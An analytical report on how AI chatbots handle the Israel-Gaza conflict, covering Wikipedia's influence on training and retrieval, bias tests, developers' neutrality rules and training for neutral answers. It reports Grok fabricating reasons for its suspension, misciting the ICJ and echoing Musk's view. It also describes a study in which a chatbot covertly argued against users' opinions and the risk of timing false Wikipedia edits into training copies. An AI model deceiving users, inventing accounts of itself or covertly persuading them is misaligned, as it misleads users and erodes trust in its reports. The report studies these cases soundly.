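Recruiting a more varied group would not be enough if its members could not object safely. The global neutrality standard that the Foundation's working group proposed in June 2026 would probably change little on Arabic Wikipedia, which already has a similar written policy. An editor there who wants to remove "martyr" from an article needs colleagues who will back the change, and an independent body to appeal to if an administrator blocks them for it.

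## What AI systems say about the conflict

A slant in Wikipedia can reach people who never open the site, because AI models learn from its articles and chatbots look things up in them. Editors' corrections reach chatbot users quickly through web searches but very slowly through training.

### Training and retrieval

A trained model has learned which words tend to go together from text its developer collected up to a certain date. On the West Bank barrier, that text includes the Wikipedia article and everything else collected on the subject, such as news reports and sites that copied Wikipedia, but the model has no copy of the article to check.

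*Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) puts Wikipedia's share of ChatGPT's training data at 3% to 5%, citing a 2023 article. The lower figure matches the one OpenAI published in 2020 for GPT-3, an early predecessor of ChatGPT. Wikipedia was about 0.6% of the text OpenAI had collected but 3% of what GPT-3 trained on, because the model went through Wikipedia more than three times during training. The leading developers no longer publish such breakdowns, so outsiders don't know the share for current models.

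Retrieval is easier to measure, because chatbots often link to the pages they have used. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of AI search engines, found that they cited Wikipedia more than any other site. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, and Wikipedia received 15.2% of those, or about 3.6% of the total. Its share was small because the engines cited a huge number of sites, most of them only once. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) also found Wikipedia among the most cited sources for most of the four assistants it covered.

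Citations are only a rough guide to which sources influence an AI system's answers. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined answers from June to September 2026 and found that 30.8% of ChatGPT's had no citations, compared with 15.6% of Gemini's. Its 651 queries seem to have been mostly commercial, so the figures for questions about Gaza could be quite different. But when an answer has no citations, a reader can't tell whether its wording comes from Wikipedia, a newspaper or a campaign group.

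### When an article changes after training

In the autumn of 2025, Wikipedia's "Israel" article said only that Israel had been accused of genocide. In December, editors changed the wording to present genocide as a fact. A model trained on the autumn text learned from the earlier version, and later edits don't change what it learned. A chatbot built on that model gets the newer wording if it retrieves the article today, so its answers could differ depending on whether it searches the web.

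AI models can also learn from versions of articles that editors have since replaced. A model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from the autumn of 2024 would have learned from both of the rival articles on the Nuseirat raid, which have since been merged. Even a short-lived edit can end up in training data if it is in the article when someone makes the copy. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that Wikipedia makes its public copies on a predictable schedule, so a person could time a false edit to get into one before editors removed it.

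When what a model learned in training conflicts with what it retrieves, its answer can contradict itself. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, gives an example. In May 2025, Microsoft's Copilot answered a Dutch question about who the pope was by naming Francis, then added that he had died on 21 April. It cited the Dutch Wikipedia article about him. The model had probably learned the name in training and taken the date from the article. In an answer about a war, the same fault could put last year's death toll next to this week's date.

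### Swapping Israel and Palestine

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested whether models judge the same act differently depending on who commits it. They wrote two versions of 61 legal scenarios set in the future, with invented places such as "Eastville". In one version, Israel commits a possible war crime against Palestine. In the other, the two swap roles and every other fact stays the same. They asked each model to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor and defend the target.

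Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored how far the two answers differed. It gave 0 to 3 points each for differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and assignment of responsibility, for a maximum of 15. Half of the 32 country pairs used were in conflict or tension, and the rest were fictional or had no recent conflict.

All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the others, by an average of 0.5 to 2.1 points. Israel and Palestine scored 4.85, making them the third most uneven pair, behind China and Taiwan (5.33) and Russia and Ukraine (5.24).

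Much of such a score is unrelated to the countries. In the same scenarios, swapping the countries changed the answers by an average of 3.78 points, while rewording only the prompt's first line changed them by 2.54.

It is also unclear which side the models favoured. By the judge's scores, 102 pairs of answers treated Israel more favourably, 75 treated Palestine more favourably, and 82 favoured neither. But when the researchers asked the judge only which side the answers favoured, the overall result favoured Palestine. In a smaller sample, the share of lopsided pairs that favoured Israel fell from 69% to 36% when the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge. Because the result depends on whether the judge can see the names, it is weak evidence about the models. The lean towards Israel over Iran was much clearer, at 171 pairs to 22, though it also shrank when the names were hidden.

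Equal treatment is a sensible standard for this test because the events are imaginary, and no reliable sources could justify treating the two sides differently. Swapping Israel and Palestine is still imperfect. Israel has an air force and Palestine does not, so a model may question a scenario simply because it is implausible. One of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs in conflict or tension. It treated the two countries more equally when the prompt told it to accept the hypothetical.

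All seven models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and they come from companies including Google, OpenAI and Mistral. The researchers tested them in English, without a system prompt and with as little reasoning as possible. The results may not hold for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as most people use them, with the developer's instructions and web search.

In a side experiment, the researchers introduced the user as a law student from one country or the other. The answers often changed, but the net shift towards the user's own country was small and statistically significant for only one model.

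### The language of the question

The language a person writes in may matter more than a stated nationality. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel used an automated process to repeatedly ask GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about casualties in 50 randomly chosen airstrikes, in both Hebrew and Arabic. According to the University of Zurich, the death tolls were on average 34% higher in Arabic than in Hebrew. The Arabic answers about Israeli strikes on Gaza also mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often and the killing of children six times as often. The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish strikes on Kurdish targets.

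The likely cause is that Arabic and Hebrew texts describe the same strikes differently, as the two Wikipedias do. Few documents give an exact death toll for a minor strike, so the model probably often guessed in line with the texts in each language. The 34% gap shows that the answers were inconsistent, but not which language's answers were more accurate.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current chatbots can search the web. Searching could close the gap if the chatbot finds the same casualty report whichever language the user writes in. It could also recreate the gap, because a question in Arabic will tend to bring up Arabic pages, and Arabic Wikipedia's article on the October 7 attacks uses Hamas's name for them as its title. Repeating the 50-strike test on current chatbots, with web search on and off, would show which effect is stronger.

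Language still affects how chatbots handle at least one related subject, antisemitism. Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026) describes a test of 800 responses in which four major platforms were much worse at recognising and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English.

### Who decides what counts as bias

In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) published a test of four models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The ADL asked each model 8,600 times how far it agreed with statements in six categories, including bias against Jews, bias against Israel, the war between Israel and Hamas, and conspiracy theories about the Holocaust. It reported anti-Jewish and anti-Israel bias in all four models. Llama had the worst results overall, while GPT and Claude did particularly badly on the war.

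Meta objected that the ADL had not tested Meta's latest model, and that people usually ask chatbots open-ended questions instead of making them choose from a list. Google said the ADL had tested a version of Gemini for developers, not the one the public uses. Meta's point about the list matters more, because an answer limited to a level of agreement can't include who holds a view or why others reject it.

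A scale of agreement works well for Holocaust denial, where there is a right answer, but badly for claims about the war on which reliable sources disagree, because the researchers must first decide which answer is unbiased. The ADL campaigns on the subject, so its choices needed outside review, as a pro-Palestinian group's would.

Academic researchers also have difficulty defining bias in this conflict. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), which compares how people and AI models label news articles, defines bias against Palestine partly as calling Palestinians terrorists. Its definition of bias against Israel includes portraying the country negatively with words such as "Zionist" or "occupation". Yet Israel's Supreme Court described the West Bank as under "belligerent occupation" in a 2004 ruling on the barrier there. A model that used the court's term could count as biased under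 this definition, and training it to avoid the term would make its answers less accurate.

### Answers to news questions

The EBU and BBC study covered news in general, not just this conflict, but it was unusually large. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used 30 questions based on what audiences had searched for and collected the answers in May and June 2025.

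The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, for instance when a linked page did not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% and missing context in 14%, and some answers had more than one of these problems. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

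Two of the questions resemble ones people ask about Israel and Gaza. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" is about whether a contested label fits, and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" requires an accurate account of a conflict with several parties. Leaving sourcing aside, 40% of the answers to the first and 46% of the answers to the second had a significant problem, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

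Chatbots can drop attribution when they draw on Wikipedia. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini replied that the gesture was part of his "appeals" to white supremacist and antisemitic communities, and cited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited the newspaper Le Monde. Gemini left out the media outlets, so a reader would think Wikipedia itself had made the accusation. The same thing could easily happen to an article that attributes a finding of genocide to a UN commission.

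These results are now old. Even in the six months or so between the BBC's first round of testing and this one, the share of answers with significant problems in its tests fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no follow-up study seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July.

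A more recent test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, was more encouraging. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Исследование NPR* (2026), popular chatbots with web access usually recognised and rebutted false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and did better than search engines. But rebutting a story that fact-checkers have already examined is easier than describing a dispute on which good sources disagree. The test also did not cover stories from Israeli state campaigns, such as Clock Tower X's websites.

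### Grok and Grokipedia

In one public failure in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

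On 11 August 2025, xAI's social network, X, briefly suspended Grok's account. When the account came back, Grok told users it had been suspended for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It cited the International Court of Justice, UN experts, Amnesty International and B'Tselem. It gave other users different explanations, including a technical fault. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok didn't know why it had happened.

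Musk was probably right that Grok didn't know why it had been suspended, because a chatbot normally can't see decisions about its own account and will produce a plausible explanation when asked. Grok was wrong to cite the court, which has not ruled on the question. But X published no detailed account of the suspension, so outsiders had only Musk's word and Grok's guesses. When an administrator locked Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article two months later, anyone could look up who had done it, when and for how long.

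Grok made a plainer error that same month when it told users that an AFP photograph of a starving nine-year-old girl in Gaza showed a child in Yemen several years earlier. AFP knew who had taken the picture, where and when, so settling the question didn't require a neutrality policy.

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, as a rival to Wikipedia. Readers can't edit articles but can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. This is like Wikipedia's edit requests for newcomers, except that Grok also wrote the articles and readers can't appeal to other editors.

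*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Grokipedia's first release with Wikipedia and found that it had borrowed heavily, though some articles differed noticeably in content, framing and tone. Grokipedia's articles were longer and had many more citations, but xAI had largely dropped Wikipedia's limits on sources, and questionable sources were more common. The researchers warned that their measure of similarity could miss a one-word change. This limitation is serious for articles about the conflict, because one that called the West Bank barrier a "security fence" would score as almost identical to one that called it an "apartheid wall".

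*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted the citations in 1,000 articles from each encyclopedia by type of source.

| Type of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic and scholarly | About 27% | About 10% |
| Government, corporate, reference, and opinion and advocacy | Lower | 1.4 to 1.9 times Wikipedia's share for each type |

In this sample, Wikipedia had more citations than Grokipedia, about 337 per article against 257. The articles must have been unusually long, which makes them a better guide to a page such as "Gaza war" than to a typical entry. Neither study focused on the conflict, but the shift from citing scholars to citing governments and advocacy groups would matter a great deal there. Wikipedia's editors have argued for years about how far to trust the ADL, NGO Monitor and Amnesty. An encyclopedia that cites such groups more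 often has more need to attribute claims to their sources, and citation counts don't show whether Grokipedia does so.

### How much a slanted answer can change opinions

Velez and his co-authors tested how much a company could influence users by covertly slanting its chatbot. They built a chatbot on DeepSeek and Claude models and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

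The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was a lack of opportunities. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

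The large effect of open persuasion fits other evidence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters, apparently because it could supply more information more quickly.

The 1-point result doesn't transfer neatly to questions about Gaza, because someone who asks whether Israel is committing genocide has already raised the subject and the chatbot doesn't need to wait for a chance to bring it up. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is a closer match. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open argument about basic income. More than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

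Opinions about Gaza are probably harder to change than opinions about basic income, which the researchers chose partly because few Americans have settled views on it. Only 10% of respondents used chatbots for news in a 2026 Reuters Institute survey cited by Advanced Television, although the share is growing. A slanted answer is therefore likely to have the most effect on people without a firm opinion, such as a student who has just heard of the West Bank barrier and wants to know what it is.

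## Writing neutrality into instructions for AI models

Developers write rules for how chatbots answer questions such as whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, partly because someone who knows little about the war may accept the first answer a chatbot gives. The rules call for neutrality, which can mean giving each side equal space, giving each view space in proportion to its support and evidence, or declining to take a position. A chatbot that declines to take a position must still choose between equal and proportional space when it describes the dispute, and the choice matters whenever one view has much more support than another.

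### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's standard is the closest to Wikipedia's. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should fairly describe significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support, and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is nearly the same as due weight, but Wikipedia measures a view's prominence in reliable sources, while OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. A view on Gaza would have different levels of acceptance among the American public, the world's governments and genocide scholars.

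OpenAI also gives different instructions for different types of question. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give context without taking a stance. But if someone asks whether genocide is justified, the model should clearly answer that genocide is wrong. The question of whether Israel is committing genocide doesn't fit neatly into either type. It is a question of fact and law, but the answer depends heavily on how one interprets the evidence of intent, and "yes" is a severe moral condemnation.

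The sample answers on objectivity don't settle this, because they cover subjects such as dog adoption, taxes and affirmative action. A more relevant sample elsewhere in the document describes the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" without attributing the word "massacre" to anyone, and adds that China censors the subject. So OpenAI evidently doesn't think a government's objection is enough to make a model hedge. It also rules out refusing to discuss a polarizing subject, on the grounds that refusal is "a form of agenda".

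Objectivity is only the default for OpenAI's models. A business that builds a product on one can tell it to argue one side, and OpenAI acknowledges that the product's users may not know. A campaign group could presumably build a one-sided chatbot about Gaza this way. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself. Other companies that customize it must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

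The company has since revised the document several times. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This applies to questions such as "Why does the world ignore the genocide in Gaza?" and "Why do people lie about genocide in Gaza?", which each assume an answer to the dispute over whether there is a genocide. A neutral reply has to point out the assumption before answering the rest.

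On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision that reorganized the guidance around five values. The revision kept the objectivity default, as 林 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can still explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user prefers. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the new version. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

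Anthropic put more emphasis on reticence in the constitution it published in January 2026. It compared its model, Claude, to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people with very different politics. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive subjects to itself. These defaults apply mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly. Like Wikipedia's phrase "seriously contested", the constitution doesn't specify how much disagreement is needed for the defaults to apply.

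xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok's outburst about South Africa. By July, the prompts told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when analysing current events, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. Under these instructions, Grok had to be balanced in its research but could then reach a conclusion. The phrase "all parties" is a poor guide to sources on Gaza, because the parties to the war are Israel and Hamas, while much of the most useful evidence comes from reporters, investigators and scholars. xAI also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, but removed this line from Grok's prompt on X within days, after Grok praised Hitler there.

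Letting Grok reach conclusions caused another problem the same month. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to name in one word the side it supported in the conflict. Grok searched for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked for what the company or its owner thought. The company added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This ruled out a bad source, but a model's information about the war comes only from its training and what it retrieves, and the instruction didn't identify a better source.

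Google's guidance for the Gemini app is less detailed. It calls for several points of view on political and other contested subjects unless the user asks for a particular one, an approach closest to balance. Google has also relied on refusal, as in 2024, when it restricted Gemini's answers about elections and sent users to Google Search instead. OpenAI's rule against avoiding sensitive subjects would discourage such refusals, although during the first hours of an attack a refusal may do less harm than a confident mistake.

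### Rules for AI that the US government buys

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless a user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. If a company breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

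The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, so new contracts should now contain the terms. Companies have to provide documents such as a summary of the model and its acceptable-use policy, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. They can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their system prompts or specifications.

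The order does not regulate the public versions of ChatGPT or Claude, but a company that sells the same model to everyone has a reason to train it to satisfy the government. The order doesn't mention Israel, and its main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. It doesn't require equal space for both sides, so a model could comply by reporting contradictory findings on Gaza and who made them. Its weakness is that the US government, as the buyer, judges compliance and has rejected the accusation of genocide, so an official could mistake an accurate summary of a UN finding for a partisan judgment.

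### How paired-prompt tests work

Developers check for political slant with paired-prompt tests. The tester writes two requests that differ only in which side they favour, such as one for an essay arguing that the West Bank barrier was necessary for Israel's security and one for an essay arguing that it was an unjustified seizure of Palestinian land. The model answers each in a separate conversation, so the first answer can't influence the second. A grader, usually another AI model, compares the two answers for depth, quality of evidence, tone and willingness to help. If one essay has three careful paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair fails. The tester repeats this for many topics and reports the share of pairs that pass.

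In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of this kind in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded responses to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four models' scores differ too little to mean much, and newer models have since replaced all four. Because grading rivals with its own model gave Anthropic an obvious conflict of interest, it repeated the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgments. Human graders agreed with each other on 85%. The topics came from American politics, so a high score doesn't show that a model treats Israelis and Palestinians evenly.

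OpenAI had published a related test a month earlier. It used about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its grader checked the answers for one-sided coverage, personal opinions, unjustified refusals and other faults. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. The second figure is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't measure how often answers about politics are biased.

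### Where symmetry conflicts with due weight

Equal effort is a fair standard when both requests ask for advocacy. A user who wants the best case for the barrier and one who wants the best case against it should get equally good essays. The standard also works for invented events, as in the test that swapped Israel and Palestine in fictional scenarios.

Grading paired answers for symmetry works badly when the question is what the evidence shows. Suppose a tester asks a model to summarize the expert findings that Israel committed genocide, then the expert findings that it did not. An accurate first answer could cite a UN commission and an association of genocide scholars, while an accurate second answer could cite individual scholars who dispute the finding, but no comparable list of investigations. A grader looking for symmetry would mark the model down for this difference, and the developer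 could raise the score by padding one answer or trimming the other.

Testers can avoid this by leaving out pairs where the evidence is one-sided, such as essays for and against the reality of the Holocaust. But they must first decide which claims are seriously contested, which is what Jimmy Wales and other Wikipedia editors were arguing about. Testers can't use the results of a paired-prompt test to make that decision, because the score depends on which pairs they included.

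*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a different kind of symmetry, called "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides. If 80% of Israel's supporters and 40% of its critics approve of one answer, and 60% of both groups approve of another, the second is more neutral by this standard. Stray rejects accuracy alone as a standard because a model can mislead people using only true facts.

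This standard can be compatible with due weight, because a supporter of Israel could agree that an answer states Israel's case fairly even if it adds that many scholars reject that case. In practice, though, people who dislike a conclusion may well call the whole answer unfair, and a developer could then win their approval by playing down the scholars' objections. Someone also has to define the sides. They could be Israelis and Palestinians, American Democrats and Republicans, or Jewish and Arab readers worldwide, and each pair could approve of a different answer. The standard would be more useful for checking whether an answer represents each side's argument properly than for deciding how much weight each argument gets.

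### Can models apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule?

Instead of inventing a new standard, a developer could tell a model to follow Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy (NPOV). Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this approach in *Seeing Like an AI*, first released in 2024 and presented at a conference in May 2026. Bayer and Bri review the paper in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*. The researchers first asked models to identify the biased edits in a set of Wikipedia edits, half of which were biased. The models were right only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some labeled edits as biased too often and others too rarely, which suggests that they applied different standards of neutrality despite being given the same policy.

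The models did better at rewriting biased text. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but also made many changes that the editors had not, some of them unrelated to neutrality. People hired online, who were not Wikipedia editors, rated the AI versions as more neutral than the editors' versions 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. These ratings don't show that the models followed the policy better, since ordinary readers can't tell from a smooth sentence whether it still matches its source.

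Individual rewrites show how hard neutrality is to judge. One sentence said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. A Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is more certain, while one version of the AI wrote "claims to treat". The AI was right to avoid endorsing the clinic, though the policy advises care with the word "claim". In another case, a model replaced "noted" in a description of a photographer with a longer phrase that was just as flattering.

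The models in that study were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one from Mistral, all several generations old. No one seems to have repeated the detection task on 2026 models. The closest study, *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026), covers only rewriting. It took 107 cases from the noticeboard where Wikipedia editors discuss neutrality disputes and asked models to fix the sentence at issue. Because editors had already flagged the sentences, the models did not have to do the detection task, at which the older models had done badly.

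The researchers wanted to know how best to give a model a policy of about 15,000 words. The usual method splits the policy into passages and retrieves those that most resemble the sentence being checked. If that sentence calls Hamas a "militant organization", the method retrieves passages about describing political movements. But the rule that applies is the one against stating disputed characterizations in Wikipedia's voice, which shares hardly any words with the sentence.

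Sun and colleagues instead had an AI model turn the policy into 119 short rules, each with a condition and an action. For each rule, a model checked whether the sentence met the condition. The rewriting model then received only the actions from the rules that applied.

| What the model received | Violations fixed by DeepSeek-V4 | Violations fixed by Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 32.7% | 6.5% |
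| Passages that resembled the sentence (best result) | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All the short rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the rules that applied | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Selecting the right rules helped only slightly. Across 107 cases, the last two rows differ by five sentences for DeepSeek and two for Qwen. Giving the models the policy in any form produced by far the largest improvement. The policy had almost certainly appeared many times in their training data, but that did little good unless it was also in the prompt. A developer who wants attribution in answers about Gaza should therefore probably put the rule in the system prompt as well as in the training.

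Even the best method left almost a third of the violations in place, and the rewrites preserved less of the original content than those DeepSeek produced without a policy. An AI model scored the results, although two people who checked 40 of the cases ranked the main methods in the same order as the model did.

### Training a model to give neutral answers

Developers can also train a model on examples of neutrality. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Google that used only 300 examples. Four writers read the opening of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, then answered questions on 89 controversial subjects, such as lowering the American drinking age. They made some answers deliberately one-sided. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 5 for neutrality, and 172 of the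 300 scored at least 3, which counted as neutral.

The researchers first trained Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 to imitate the 132 best answers. They trained only a small add-on, because adjusting the whole model on so few examples made it worse at unfamiliar topics. Next they used all 300 examples to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' ratings. One-sided examples are useless for imitation, but they help the reward model learn what to penalize. Finally, in reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

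The team then asked 1,190 new questions, including some on 30 topics that were not in the training data. With instructions to be neutral, the original PaLM 2 gave neutral answers about 80% of the time. Imitation raised this to 97.1%, and reinforcement learning to 99.1%. Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference to quality, raising the share of answers with supporting details from 60% to 85% and the share that avoided oversimplifying from 69% to 91%. The model did about as well on the unfamiliar topics. Another Google model, Gemini 1.5, judged the answers. It had matched the human labels on 95% of the original examples.

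However, the neutrality the model learned differs from Wikipedia's. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately dropped the priority given to scientific evidence, so a peer-reviewed study could appear on equal terms with a widespread moral belief. They left out subjects with a scientific consensus and chose ethical dilemmas on which large parts of the public disagree. This approach is reasonable for a question like the drinking age, but poor for a question about what an army did and why.

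Vague attribution also received high ratings. An answer that scored 4 out of 5 said that "on one side, people think" the drinking age should fall, and that people on the other side disagree. Wikipedia's policy rejects this kind of wording. A model trained on such examples will also learn to write "some say" in answers about Gaza.

The examples may also have underrepresented the hardest subjects. All the writers reported distress at some point, and their answers on topics personal to them took more rounds of revision. The team encouraged them to write about other topics and dropped any example that colleagues had not approved after two revisions. Developers who used the same procedure for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict could easily discard the examples they most needed.

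### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?" A developer could train the model to state an answer as fact:

> Yes. Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. It has killed tens of thousands of Palestinians and destroyed their homes and hospitals, with the aim of destroying them as a group.

It could give two sides equal space:

> Some people say yes, citing the number of civilians killed, the destruction of homes, the limits on food and aid, and statements by Israeli officials. Others say no, citing Israel's stated aim of defeating Hamas, its warnings before attacks, and Hamas's practice of fighting among civilians.

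Or it could attribute each position and explain the standing of whoever holds it:

> No international court has given a final ruling on whether Israel committed genocide. South Africa brought a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in 2023, but the court has so far issued only interim orders. A UN commission of inquiry, whose independent members do not speak for the whole UN, concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. Amnesty International, the Israeli group B'Tselem and the International Association of Genocide Scholars reached the same conclusion, though none of these findings is legally binding. Israel rejects the accusation and says it is fighting Hamas, and the United States has supported it. Many genocide scholars agree with the commission, but others argue that the evidence does not show an intent to destroy the Palestinians as a group, which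 the legal definition requires.

| Rule | Stated as fact | Equal space | Attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute seriously contested claims | Disputed | Breaks it | Meets it |
| Weight views by reliable sources | Breaks it | Breaks it unless the sources are evenly split | Largely meets it |
| Treat both sides equally | Breaks it | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Take no position | Breaks it | Meets it | Meets it |

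The disputed entry comes from the argument over the Wikipedia article, in which Wales's critics thought the policy allowed a flat "yes" and Wales disagreed. A flat "no" would break the policy on either reading, because it would state as fact something that a UN commission and many scholars reject. Either answer would also leave out significant views, which Wikipedia's policy and OpenAI's rules both require a writer to describe.

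The equal answer would do well in a paired-prompt test, and probably in Google's neutrality ratings too. But a reader would not learn from it that any court, commission or scholars' association had considered the question. The attributed answer gives more space to the findings of genocide than to the objections, so it fails a strict test of equal treatment.

The attributed answer still involves choices. Opening with the court makes the question look less settled than opening with the UN commission would. Putting the court first is defensible because its final judgment would bind Israel, and no other body's finding can. The word "many" leaves the share of specialists unclear, but "most" would require a count that both sides accept. The scholars' association is an imperfect guide to that share because its resolution passed with 86% of the votes, but only about 28% of members voted.

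Dates and legal details matter too. The user asked whether Israel "is committing" genocide, but the findings in the answer all predate the October 2025 ceasefire, so they can't establish what is happening now. In its first order, from January 2024, the court found it plausible that Palestinians had rights under the Genocide Convention that needed protection. Many news reports wrongly said it had found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide, and a model that learned from those reports could repeat the error even if it attributed every claim to a source.

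A user can also make attribution impossible by demanding a one-word answer, as Willison did with Grok, because a single word, like an article title, has no room to say who holds the view. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who insists that the model pick a side in an unnamed debate, the model flips an imaginary coin, which would be grotesque if the question were about genocide. "Disputed" would at least be accurate, though the user would have to ask again to find out who disputes it.

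## Overseeing AI answers with Wikipedia's procedures

Even with a rule requiring attribution, a developer must decide which sources the chatbot retrieves and whether "many scholars" is a fair description, and users need somewhere to complain about answers they think are wrong. Wikipedia has a procedure for each of these jobs. Some would suit an AI company well, while others make sense only where many rivals edit the same page.

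The table pairs each procedure with something that could do the same job for an AI system. These pairings are inferences from how the procedures work, not a developer's published plan, and so are the suggestions below unless attributed to someone. Two of the trials come from social media: Community Notes, which lets users of X attach explanations to misleading posts, and the Oversight Board, a panel Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

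| Wikipedia procedure | Job | AI counterpart | Has anyone tried it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source ratings | Decide how far to trust a source | Ratings by subject for retrieval, with published reasons | Partly, in medicine | One mistake can affect every answer |
| Contentious topics | Take more care where disputes are likely | A public list of subjects with stricter sourcing and testing | Crudely, when Google restricted answers about elections | Can turn into refusal |
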